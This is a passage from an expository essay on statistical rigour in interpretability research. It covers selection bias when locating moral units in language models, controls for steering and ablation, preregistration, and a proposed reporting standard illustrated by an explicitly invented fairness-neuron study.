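To estimate the bias with the bootstrap, the researcher draws a new set of prompts at random from her own, with replacement, and repeats the search. For the unit it selects, she subtracts the estimate in the original data from the estimate in the resampled data. She averages this difference over several hundred repetitions and subtracts the average from her original result.

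Researchers routinely report peaks in brain images, and Davenport and Nichols (2019) proposed using resampling to correct the effects estimated there. A peak is selected twice, because it must pass a threshold and be higher than its neighbours. Their method corrects the raw signal change, Cohen's *d* and partial *R*² (the share of the remaining variance that an effect explains). The equivalent for a language model would be the highest separation across its layers.

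The bootstrap corrects too little when the candidates are equally good. It resamples from data in which the estimates already differ by chance, so the candidates appear further apart than they are. For 32 equal layers with independent errors, it removes on average 1/√2, or 71 per cent, of the bias. In the earlier example, where the best layer's estimate was 0.91 and the true *d* was 0.5, the corrected value would average about 0.62.

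### Near-ties and clear winners

Berman and colleagues compared these approaches in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. Here *d* is the true difference between the treatments. The table gives the methods they recommend for each aim.

| Aim | Tie (*d* = 0) | Moderate gap (*d* = 0.2 to 0.5) | Clear winner (*d* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least bias in the winner's estimate | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
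| Reliable intervals for the winner | Sample splitting | Empirical likelihood or hybrid intervals | No correction |
| Picking the better treatment | Makes no difference | Choose on all the data | Choose on all the data |

Empirical likelihood builds intervals without assuming that the data are normal, and one version adjusts its cut-off when the candidates are close. The hybrid method builds a conditional interval and limits its length.

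They also ran a simulation modelled on a commercial testing platform, where 82 per cent of the options had no effect. With few options, cross-fitting had the least bias, but shrinkage had the smallest average squared error. Shrinkage estimates are somewhat biased, but they vary less than cross-fitted ones.

Neighbouring layers of a language model share most of their hidden state and seldom differ by anything like 0.8, so the best layers will usually be nearly tied. Splitting the prompts then makes the researcher more likely to choose a worse layer. Suppose one layer truly beats another by 0.2, and each layer's estimate has an independent error with a standard error of 0.2 when she uses all the prompts. She picks the worse layer 24 per cent of the time with all the prompts and 31 per cent of the time with half of them. She can instead choose the layer using all the prompts and report the cross-fitted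 estimate beside it. That estimate will tend to be slightly low for the layer she chose, because choosing on half the prompts is less reliable.

### When the two halves are not independent

Fithian and colleagues warn that some data, such as measurements taken close together in time or space, do not divide into independent parts. Paraphrases cause the same problem. In the earlier example, five moral and five neutral stories each have ten wordings, whose activations correlate at 0.8. If the researcher splits the 100 prompts at random, nearly every story will have wordings in both halves, and the errors in the two halves will correlate at about 0.95.

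If none of her 10,000 neurons responds to moral content, roughly 1,100 will still pass the 0.001 cut-off in the first half, with an average |*d*| of about 1.2. The same neurons will average about 1.1 in the second half, which looks like an excellent replication even though every true effect is zero. She should put all the wordings of a story in the same half. She would then see that she has only five moral stories to divide.

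Random halves of the data also share any quirk of the template, such as the ending "is morally". A researcher with several templates can select using all but one, measure the effect on the one left out, and repeat this for each template. Her uncertainty then depends on how much the results vary between templates, and with four templates she has only four results from which to estimate that variation.

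A held-out set also becomes less useful if she keeps reusing it. Suppose she measures her neurons on the second half, is disappointed, changes the layer, and measures again. Keeping the best of four versions can again add about one standard error to the estimated effect, which is 0.28 with 25 prompts per group. The same inflation happens more slowly when many research groups tune their methods on one public benchmark. She can avoid it by making her changes on the second half and keeping a third set for a single final measurement.

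Holding out data does not correct for some kinds of selection. A researcher might group stories by the model's hidden states, call one group "moral", and test which neurons differ between the groups. Neufeld and colleagues explain that splitting the data fails for groups found this way, because the researcher has to use the held-out stories' hidden states to assign them to groups, and those hidden states are the data she wants to test.

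Splitting the data into independent halves does not prevent inflated estimates if the models fitted to each half make the same mistake. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied algorithms that assign people to options, such as refugees to cities, and then use a predictive model to estimate how much the assignment helped. They simulated refugees for whom no assignment could beat a random one, yet the usual evaluation still showed employment gains of about 60 per cent. They also prove that such false gains can arise even when the assignment and evaluation models are trained on separate halves of the data. If both models are too simple, or both pull uncertain predictions towards zero, they share systematic errors that the assignments exploit.

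A probe can cause the same problem. Suppose a researcher trains one probe for care on half of her texts, uses it to pick a model's most caring replies, and scores those replies with a second probe trained on the other half. If both probes give too much weight to the word "hurt", the chosen replies will contain it often and the second probe will score them too high. Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluations based on real outcomes instead of predicted ones. Here that would mean asking people to rate the replies.

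## What steering and ablation add

Splitting the prompts corrects for selection, but it only repeats the original measurement on new text. Steering and ablation measure how the model's output changes when its activations are altered. For example, a researcher might pick neurons because they respond to moral prompts, then ablate them and find that the model's moral judgements change. She did not use those judgements to pick the neurons, so if the neurons had responded to moral prompts only by chance, ablating them should affect the judgements no more than ablating any others. Many researchers therefore regard intervention as a way to avoid circularity.

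A researcher fully avoids the circularity only if she ablates the neurons on new prompts. To a first approximation, zeroing a neuron changes the output by the neuron's activation times the output's sensitivity to it, so a neuron whose activation happened to be high on the selection prompts will also have an unusually large effect when she ablates it on those prompts. Even with new prompts, she has avoided circularity only in choosing the neurons. If she looks at the judgements to decide which layer to change, how strongly to change it, how many units to include or which questionnaire to report, she has still selected on the outcome.

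### The top 1 per cent

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain with a localizer task that contrasts sentences with lists of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same task on language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each twelve items long, and recorded the hidden state after every layer, treating each number in it as a unit. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total. They computed a *t* statistic for each unit's difference between sentences and non-words and kept the 1 per cent with the highest values, about 1,310 units.

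They located such units in 18 models and ran the ablation tests on ten. Zeroing the top 0.125 per cent of units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by a *d* of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. The benchmarks were not used to choose the units, so the ablation tested them on a new outcome.

The same method worked less well for social reasoning. The localizer contrasts ten stories in which someone holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. Removing the top 1 per cent of units damaged answers about characters' beliefs more than removing random units did, but only in some models, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct. Results for mathematics were equally mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues report small p-values for four models with social specialisation and three with mathematical specialisation. These seem to be the models in which the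 ablation had worked, and if so, the p-values do not account for their having been selected from ten.

Like the 15 per cent rule that Han and colleagues used, a top 1 per cent rule always selects its full percentage of units, even from pure noise. With ten stories per group, noise alone would give about 1,310 of the 131,072 units (1 per cent) a *d* above 1.14, whereas with 240 items per group that threshold would be only 0.21. The social localizer may have failed in some models because twenty stories are too few to rank so many units.

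### High-contrast units against low-contrast ones

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the social and mathematical localizers more thoroughly, on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. The researchers zeroed the top 1 per cent of units, the bottom 1 per cent, or a random 1 per cent (15 draws per model). Zeroing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the controls did on any of six benchmarks. On one mathematics benchmark, zeroing the bottom units lowered accuracy the most.

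The bottom units may be a poor control. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active units, but if the ranking used the signed contrast, they would be the units that respond most strongly to the control stories, and there is no reason to expect those to be unimportant. Units with a contrast near zero would be a clearer comparison. Another result does not depend on this control. On all three social benchmarks, removing the units found by the mathematical localizer did more damage than removing those found by the social one. A researcher who has located "care units" should run the same check by comparing them with units located in the same way for something unrelated to care.

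Localizers have done better on grammar. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, they used 500 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to choose the top 1 per cent of units, then ablated those units and tested the model on another 500 pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for random units. Much of this came from two models, whose accuracy fell by 20.9 and 12.7 per cent. The average fall in the other five was 3.9 per cent, and one of them barely changed.

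To check that a few erratic units weren't ranking highest every time, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them ungrammatical. Units chosen from two halves of these data overlapped by 1.03 per cent, about what chance would produce. With the real labels, the overlap was between 63 and 95 per cent. But ablation did not do the most damage on the phenomena with the most consistent units, so finding the same units twice doesn't guarantee that they matter to the model's answers.

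### Fixing the layer and strength in advance

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering settings on one set of questions and tested them on another. Raj steered four models towards or away from seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across 109 settings, steering changed the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new ones. Selection therefore added almost nothing to the measured effect, probably because the effects were large and the best layers were close together.

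The findings on side effects replicated much less well. Raj looked for settings that, with 95 per cent confidence, lowered the model's score by no more than one percentage point on each of three general tests. Of the 24 settings that met this limit, only 9 met it again on new questions. The limit was very strict for tests of this size. A harmless vector that changed one answer in twenty, equally often for better and for worse, would usually fail at least one of three tests with about 1,500 questions each. Some of the 24 settings probably qualified by luck and then failed on the new questions. With a limit of three points, 44 of 55 settings qualified again.

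### Fair comparisons for a moral intervention

A comparison with random units is fair only if removing them disturbs the model about as much as removing the selected units does. Zeroing a set of units at one layer moves the hidden state by the square root of the sum of their squared activations. If the selected units are three times as active as the random ones, zeroing them moves the hidden state three times as far, whatever they represent. For each selected unit, the researcher should draw a random unit from the same layer with a similar average activation. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew random units from all the unselected units in the model, so differences in layer and activation size may explain part of the gap they found.

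The usual control for steering is a random direction of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain that this control is easy to beat because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction that matters. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts, so the researchers adjusted the strength of each vector until each changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Even then, none of 320 random directions had as large an effect as their anti-sycophancy direction in Qwen3-14B.

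A harder control uses the same pairs of examples but randomly swaps which member of each pair counts as positive. Four of 320 such directions had a larger effect than the real one, and all four pointed nearly the same way as it did, with cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. The differences within pairs share a large component that random swaps seldom cancel completely, and the researcher then scales up whatever remains to full strength. Using more pairs doesn't help, because it shrinks the rest of the vector as much as it shrinks what is left of the shared component. A quarter of the swapped directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, and about as many pointed the opposite way. The average effect of such controls can therefore be close to zero even when many of them have large effects, so the right comparison is with their whole distribution.

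Directions for other concepts are another useful control. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense. They scored each vector relative to the effect of copying in the hidden states from a prompt that demonstrated the task correctly. The past-tense vector scored 0.54 and a random direction of equal length scored 0.18, but an equally long vector for a different task scored at least 0.61. The gap between the past-tense vector and the random direction was therefore not good evidence of specificity. In Llama, by contrast, a vector for translating into Spanish scored 0.82 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.09. For a care direction, suitable comparisons would be directions for manners, unpleasantness or formality, built from the same number of pairs in the same format.

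The outcomes need controls too. Yu and colleagues ran MMLU on 11 of their 14 models and found that steering with foundation directions lowered scores by at most 2.25 points in the range they used. The steering had therefore not broadly damaged the models, but this doesn't show that its effect was specific to morality. A vector that made a model harsher about theft, table manners and bad cooking alike could also leave its MMLU score unchanged. Detecting this would require questions about manners and cooking, just as it took the matched pairs to show that the heads in the study by Liga and colleagues were not specifically moral. General tests can also miss damage. In Raj's study, settings chosen to lower scores on the general tests by at most three points reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by an average of 10 points, although with 64 problems the fall was statistically clear in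 only 14 of 56 cases.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered a Llama 2 model on 36 sets of questions about its personality, politics, ethics and other attitudes. The average effect was in the intended direction for all seven ways of building the vectors. However, steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the set.

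An average can hide prompts that move the wrong way. If the effects on individual prompts follow a bell curve and a third of them are negative, the mean is 0.43 standard deviations above zero. With 500 prompts, it is 9.6 standard errors above zero, so the p-value is tiny. Adding prompts would make the average more certain, but a third would still move the wrong way. Luo and colleagues therefore tested the worst-affected prompts separately. Their direction raised the preference for the intended answer by 4.2 on average over 128 prompts, but the seventh-worst prompt moved 1.5 the wrong way.

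The prompts that respond may also have something in common. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, describes an SAE feature that seemed to matter for a whole task about names but was involved only when the names came in one order. The post recommends reporting the variance along with the mean, but warns that trying many explanations for the variance looks like p-hacking, since one will usually fit by chance. A histogram of the change on every prompt, next to one for the control directions, shows more than the variance does. For example, it may have two peaks if a care vector works on stories about injury and reverses on stories about neglect.

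Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired hidden states pointed in similar directions, which researchers can check before steering. Braun (2026) concludes in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a single direction is too simple an approximation for many behaviours.

### A real effect by an unusual route

A successful intervention shows one way a model can produce an answer, which may not be the way it normally does. Shih and colleagues used vectors that were 26 times (Llama) and 77 times (Qwen) as long as the typical change in the hidden state when they replaced a misleading prompt with a correct one. Scaled down to that natural size, the vectors had less than 2 per cent of the reference effect. Shih and colleagues tested one task per model and chose settings where steering was strong, so other effective vectors may be closer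 to natural size.

Even small edits can create hidden states that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural states fill a circle of radius *r*, and a researcher combines the first number of the state (*r*, 0) with the second number of (0, *r*). The result, (*r*, *r*), lies outside the circle, 1.41*r* from its centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But the new state may activate connections that ordinary text never uses, and if these happen to produce the predicted answer, the experiment will seem to confirm a false account of how the model works. Grant and colleagues found unnatural states with three common methods, but demonstrated the harmful kind only in artificial examples, so nobody knows how often it misleads real studies.

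Training a direction to have a large effect adds another form of selection. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) asked why learned directions often change a model's answer more than copying the entire hidden state does. For a film review in a small Qwen model, one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole state. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of −2. The direction had therefore left out the parts of the state that, on balance, pulled the other way, which doesn't necessarily make it a purer representation of sentiment. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole state instead of maximising the change, most of the excess disappeared. Earlier researchers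 had attributed one such case to a normally dormant pathway in the network, but others disputed that interpretation.

### Units with a backup

An intervention can also miss a unit's real role. Suppose that two attention heads both carry the information that a child is being mocked, and either one is enough for the model to condemn the mockery. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so ablating heads one at a time would make both look irrelevant, even though removing both would stop the model from condemning the mockery. A model with 512 heads has 130,816 pairs to test, and reporting the most damaging pair reintroduces selection bias.

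Shih and colleagues found that intervening at a single layer can miss information the model uses. They copied the last token's hidden state from a run on a correct prompt into a run on a misleading one. Copying it at one layer had almost no effect. When they copied the states at that layer and every later one, the model preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts. A single copy may not have been enough because later layers can still draw on the misleading examples through earlier tokens.

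### Changing the answers to a questionnaire

Most tests of moral steering use multiple-choice questions, where a vector can change the score without changing any moral judgement. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions that asked whether behaviour in a given setting was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). They then kept the same vectors but changed which answer each letter stood for. A vector meant to steer towards "expected" should then favour the new letter for "expected", and if it still favours C, it was steering towards the letter.

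The table gives the average change in preference across four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Towards the original letter | Towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
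| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the two explanations predict the same score, so a standard evaluation could not have distinguished them. When Gao and colleagues built the vectors from hidden states taken before the answer options appeared, the effect on the letters fell by 98 per cent. But on a different dataset of social judgements, the vectors followed the meaning under all five new assignments. In a broader test that also varied the symbols and their order, Qwen followed the meaning more than the symbol.

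Multiple-choice results can also differ from what a model writes freely. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector made the models choose refusing answers much more often but did not make them refuse more in open conversation, while the sycophancy vector did the reverse.

In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave a moral foundations questionnaire to six models. Three gave flat or middling answers that looked nearly human on average but did not depend on what the items said. Steering with a vector built from a single pair of prompts flattened the whole profile instead of changing the score for one foundation. Anyone who saw only the care score might have mistaken this for a change specific to care.

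The timing of the intervention also matters. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered one small Llama model at different points in a conversation that ended with a request for the model to rate itself on a numerical scale. Steering before the request moved the internal score by 9 to 16 standard deviations but, with one exception, hardly changed the rating. Steering from the request onwards had between 68 and 104 per cent of the full effect. The vector mostly changed how the model answered the question, and the rating was a poor guide to the model's earlier state.

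A stronger test is whether the model uses the altered state in whatever it does next. Shih and colleagues showed this for a state much simpler than a value. They trained a model to track a hidden bit through a series of moves, then changed the bit internally without altering the visible text. The model applied the next move to the changed bit 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, and when they changed the move, the result changed accordingly. If steering strengthened a model's concern for care in this way, the model would approve more of comforting a crying child and less of mocking one, whichever answer letter stood for approval. This still would not show that the model itself holds the value, because to hold it, the model would have to give care some priority over its other goals without the steering vector.

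## A standard for claims about encoded ethics

Interpretability researchers have no agreed rules for reporting that a model encodes a value. Several recent papers propose rules for parts of the problem, and brain imaging has had detailed guidelines since 2016. None of these addresses values specifically, so a standard for moral claims also needs requirements based on the studies of moral units.

### Existing proposals

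Méloux and colleagues follow their dead salmon argument with a workflow. Researchers first state what behaviour they want to explain, on which texts, with what kind of explanation, and how they will measure error. They report how much their best explanation still gets wrong, whether other explanations fit equally well, and how uncertain the result is. They test it against an explicit null, such as an untrained network or shuffled labels. Finally, they state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternative explanations they have not ruled out.

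The step about rival explanations is the least familiar, and a toy network shows why it matters. Two nodes each copy the input, and the output is on if either node is on. A circuit containing only one of the nodes reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, whichever node it is. The two possible circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest does not decide between them. Only setting each node by hand shows that both affect the output. A researcher who found one of these circuits in a language model would be wrong to call it "the fairness circuit", even though it reproduces the model's behaviour.

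Lin and Liu (2026) propose a narrower rule in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. A paper should say in its abstract whether its claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. It should number its assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each, and explain how the conclusion would change if one failed. Lin and Liu found no section devoted to such assumptions in the main text of ten papers, although six discussed them in part. Their second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, which would seldom reveal whether a paper had one.

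The brain imaging guidelines are much more detailed. *Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing in Neuroimaging using MRI* (Nichols, Das and colleagues, 2016), written on behalf of a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping (OHBM), lists more than 100 items. When OHBM's members voted on the guidelines, 96 per cent of ballots were in favour. OHBM later produced similar guidance for recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity.

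Several items in the guidelines apply directly to language models. Researchers should list every effect they tested, including those left out of the paper, and share complete maps as well as the significant parts. They should also list every analysis they tried, because a successful classifier is weaker evidence if it was the tenth attempt. When they summarise selected voxels, they should say whether the selection used independent data. If it did not, the guidelines suggest describing the values as "susceptible to selection bias", but a table in the same document advises against giving any p-value or *R*² for such a region. The committee included both Nichols and Kriegeskorte, who had disagreed in 2010 about whether to report circular estimates. Liga and colleagues report theirs with the warning that "every estimate in this section is inflated by selection".

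### Separating exploration from confirmation

A circular estimate does little harm if it is part of an exploratory search and nobody uses it as a measurement. Makin and Orban de Xivry accept exploratory analyses when researchers label them as such, but not as the basis for strong conclusions. They also point out that researchers can preregister a study after a first experiment, before trying to replicate it. This suits interpretability well, because a researcher can search freely, write down what she expects to find on new prompts, and then test that prediction.

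*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of small language models, registered four hypotheses after a pilot and required each to hold in all nine training conditions. It reports the confirmatory results before the exploratory ones.

In brain imaging, preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Nichols and colleagues recommend it as the strongest protection against inventing a hypothesis to fit the results. They also describe blinded analysis, in which the labels stay hidden or scrambled until the researchers have settled on their methods. In a language model study, a colleague could easily scramble the labels "fair" and "unfair" while the researcher develops her code.

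A few studies of models' internals already preregister. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines how researchers evaluate automatic descriptions of neurons, fixed decision rules for its follow-up analyses and added the outcomes without editing the rules. It also lists the analyses that were not preregistered. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares representations across models, lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome, including the failures. It also states that its confidence intervals account for the choice of vision models but not for the choice of test inputs.

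*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn theories into code, went further. Its plan included the sentence to be published for each possible verdict, and an outside timestamp fixed the plan's date. The verdict was "not supported", with 19 of 108 criteria met. Writing the sentence in advance is especially useful for moral claims, because the same number could otherwise be reported as "responds to unfair scenes" or as "encodes fairness".

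### Five claims and the evidence they need

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the kind of evidence behind them. If a probe predicts whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the hidden state changes how often the model refuses, she may say that it has this effect under the conditions she tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism. She needs even stronger evidence to claim that a model that gave a particular harmful answer would have refused if its hidden state had been different.

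Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. "Encodes" was one of the ambiguous verbs. Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, so the figure does not measure how often papers are wrong.

Claims about values also need tests of whether a unit is specific to morality and whether the result holds across models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests registering an analysis for a model that does not exist yet, on the grounds that a prompt or setting that produces the desired answer in one model often fails in another. The plan must state which future models will qualify, so that researchers cannot wait for one that gives the answer they want.

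| Claim | Minimum evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable: a probe can tell whether a text involves the value | Accuracy on new texts, compared with word counts and an untrained network | Joshi and colleagues for the claim, Méloux and colleagues for the untrained network; word counts inferred from studies of moral probes |
| Selective: certain units respond more to the value than to neutral text | An effect size with an interval, measured on fresh prompts, and a permutation test that repeats the search | Nichols and colleagues for independent data; the repeated search inferred from tests that left it out |
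| Specifically moral | The same units compared on non-moral norms and unpleasant events, without cue words such as "morally" | Inferred from the matched pairs of Liga and colleagues |
| Causally used | Ablation or steering on fresh prompts, with matched control units and non-moral outcomes | Joshi and colleagues for the claim; the controls inferred from studies of steering and ablation |
| Stable | The same procedure, unchanged, on other models and with other prompt templates | The proposal to preregister for the next model; new templates inferred from failures on reworded prompts |

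A unit can meet a later requirement in this table without meeting an earlier one. For example, the attention heads that Liga and colleagues located affect moral verdicts but are not specifically moral. A claim about one value, such as fairness, also requires a comparison with other moral values. To test stability, a researcher repeats the whole search in each model.

### An invented search for fairness neurons

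The following study and its numbers are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a language model has neurons for fairness. The model has 16 layers with 8,192 neurons each, or 131,072 in total. She writes 50 scenes in which someone cheats or takes more than their share, and 50 neutral ones. She measures each neuron's activation in two ways, at the last token and averaged over the text, and keeps the 20 neurons with the highest *d* under the better measure. Their average *d* is 1.08.

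She then shuffles the labels 999 times and repeats the whole search each time, including the choice between the two readings. The shuffled searches typically find 20 neurons with an average *d* of 0.82, and the highest average is 1.02. The p-value is therefore 1/1,000. The neurons' activity does depend on whether a scene is unfair, but the same search on shuffled labels typically gives an effect three quarters as large.

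Next, she fixes and registers the list of neurons, the reading and the planned comparisons, with a rule for interpreting the results. If the whole 95 per cent interval for a difference lies above 0.2, she will say that the neurons respond more strongly to unfair scenes. If it lies between −0.2 and 0.2, she will say that their responses do not differ meaningfully. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

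Other people now write 400 scenes in new templates: 100 unfair, 100 neutral, 100 cruel, and 100 rude or imprudent. Each rude or imprudent scene shares its setting with an unfair one. For example, in the unfair scene a guest takes so much cake that others get none, and in its imprudent counterpart a guest eats so much cake that he feels ill. Raters who do not know the intended categories check all the scenes.

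On the fresh scenes, the average *d* between unfair and neutral falls to 0.60. Most or all of the drop could be due to selection, but some may come from the new wording. The neurons respond almost as strongly to cruelty as to unfairness, so they are not fairness neurons. The results don't settle whether they respond more strongly to moral wrongs than to rudeness and imprudence.

She also runs the search and the fresh measurement on 20 untrained copies of the model. Their average *d* on fresh scenes is 0.20 and the highest is 0.31. The trained model's *d* is higher than all 20, so the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

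She ablates the 20 neurons by replacing their outputs with their averages, then measures how strongly the model prefers condemning the act to approving it. This preference falls by 6 per cent on new unfair scenes and 5 per cent on rude or imprudent ones. Ablating any of 100 random sets of neurons, matched for layer and typical activation, never lowers it by more than 2 per cent on either kind of scene.

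| Result | Original scenes | What this permits | Fresh scenes (95% interval) | What this permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d*, unfair against neutral | 1.08 | "An exploratory search selected these neurons, so 1.08 is probably too high." | 0.60 (0.44 to 0.76) | "The neurons respond more to unfair scenes than to neutral ones." |
| *d*, unfair against rude or imprudent | Not tested | Nothing | 0.25 (0.09 to 0.41) | "They respond somewhat more to unfairness, but the difference may be very small." |
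| *d*, unfair against cruel | Not tested | Nothing | 0.03 (−0.13 to 0.19) | "They have no meaningful preference for unfairness over cruelty." |
| Fall in preference after ablation, unfair scenes | 9% | "Ablation affected verdicts on the scenes used in the search." | 6% | "The neurons make a small contribution to the model's verdicts." |

Her abstract can say that 20 neurons in this model respond moderately more to unfair scenes than to neutral ones, respond about as strongly to cruelty as to unfairness, and slightly influence the model's verdicts on several kinds of bad conduct. It should name the model, because she tested only one. Without the fresh scenes, she might have announced "fairness neurons with a very large effect (*d* = 1.08) that drive moral judgement".

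She could also make a more demanding prediction. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) shows how to strengthen a vague hypothesis about selective neurons step by step. The strongest version predicts that ablating a neuron will do damage in proportion to its selectivity, and compares that damage with the effect of removing a direction spread across many neurons. If ablating her most selective neurons did no more damage than ablating the least selective of the 20, selectivity for unfairness would be a poor explanation of why ablation changes the verdicts.

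### Checking a finished paper

Readers usually can't rerun a study, but they can check what evidence the paper reports and weaken its wording to match that evidence. The items below on independent data and the number of analyses come from Nichols and colleagues, the one on untrained networks from Méloux and colleagues, and the one on causal language from Makin and Orban de Xivry. The other items and the suggested wordings are inferences from the studies of moral units.

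| Question | Wording if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers measure the effect on prompts they had not used for any choice? | "In an exploratory search, the selected units responded to moral text. The reported size is probably too large." |
| Do they list the units, layers and settings they tried? | "This is the best of an unknown number of analyses." |
| Did the significance test repeat the search? | "The p-value does not account for the search." |
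| Did the result hold with new templates and without cue words? | "The units respond to moral prompts in this format." |
| Did they compare moral text with other norms? | "The units distinguish moral from neutral text." |
| Did the trained model beat untrained copies and word counts? | "The information is present, but training may not have added it." |
| Did they intervene on the units, with suitable controls? | "The units respond to" or "predict", but not "control" or "drive". |
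| Did they test other models? | "In this model", with its name. |

A very large effect is a reason to look more closely at how the researchers chose the units. Makin and Orban de Xivry suggest that reviewers ask for a simulation showing that the same analysis does not produce the result from noise. They add that some kinds of selective analysis are almost impossible to detect without preregistration, so a paper can appear to pass every check because its authors did not report the other analyses they tried.

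### Cost and lost power

In response to the concern that running all these tests on a large model takes too much computation, Méloux and colleagues say that the methods they discuss require no retraining, that researchers can reuse stored activations for many of the calculations, and that 20 null models are enough for a p-value below 0.05. The invented study would be practical to run on a small model, since it would need about 27,000 runs on short texts, most of them for the random ablations.

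However, some of the controls that require the least computation are of limited use. Randomly rotating the hidden states takes almost no computation, but a linear probe can score equally well on the rotated states. With only 20 untrained copies, one that matches the trained model by chance is enough to make the result non-significant. Checking hundreds of scenes takes people's time regardless of the model's size. When a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can't run most of these tests.

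Strict standards also make real effects easier to miss, because researchers must set prompts aside and correct for many tests. Showing every result, including those below the threshold, partly addresses this. Taylor and colleagues give an example from an imaging study of attention. The usual figure showed activity in one area on the right side of the brain, suggesting that only that side was involved. When they also displayed the weaker results, similar activity appeared on the left. In the invented study, researchers could likewise plot all 131,072 neurons. But displaying a weak effect does not establish that it is real, and if good prompts are scarce, some true effects will remain unconfirmed.

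### Exploration, checklists and usefulness

A standard for moral claims can exempt exploratory work, as Méloux and colleagues do in their framework, because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses. Without an exemption, formal rules might discourage researchers from looking for anything unexpected. The invented researcher could have tried any number of readings before she froze her choices. However, the label "exploratory" may appear in the methods section but not in the title, and later papers may cite the inflated number without it. Putting the label in the same sentence as the number makes this less likely.

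A completed checklist can also give false assurance. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to distinguish substantive answers from perfunctory ones. Their own audit suggests reviewers will find it difficult to tell them apart. Two people using the same rules agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57 per cent of cases, not far above chance (a kappa of 0.26).

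Even the word "preregistered" covers different practices. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, uses it to mean that the researchers saved predictions in their own repository with a timestamp and a hash, a code that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper discloses this. The hash can show that the file has not changed since the researchers made it, but outsiders have to trust them about the date and about whether they wrote other predictions. No form of registration can show whether the moral scenes were good. Nichols and colleagues did not intend their lists as inflexible requirements, and a paper that explains why it skipped an item may be more informative than one that satisfies every item.

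Some researchers think usefulness matters more than inference. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues propose judging interpretability by its success on practical tasks chosen to serve a larger goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success matters only if it carries over to the real goal, and they cite probes on SAE features that failed when the data changed. Méloux and colleagues add that a test of usefulness with no null model or measure of uncertainty can still produce spurious findings, or "dead salmons".

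The practical view is right about many tools. If a company uses 20 neurons to flag harmful replies, it mainly needs to know how often the filter fails on realistic new conversations. It may not matter whether the neurons detect harm or the word "hurt", at least until people describe harm in other words. A low error rate justifies using the filter, but it doesn't show that the model encodes care.
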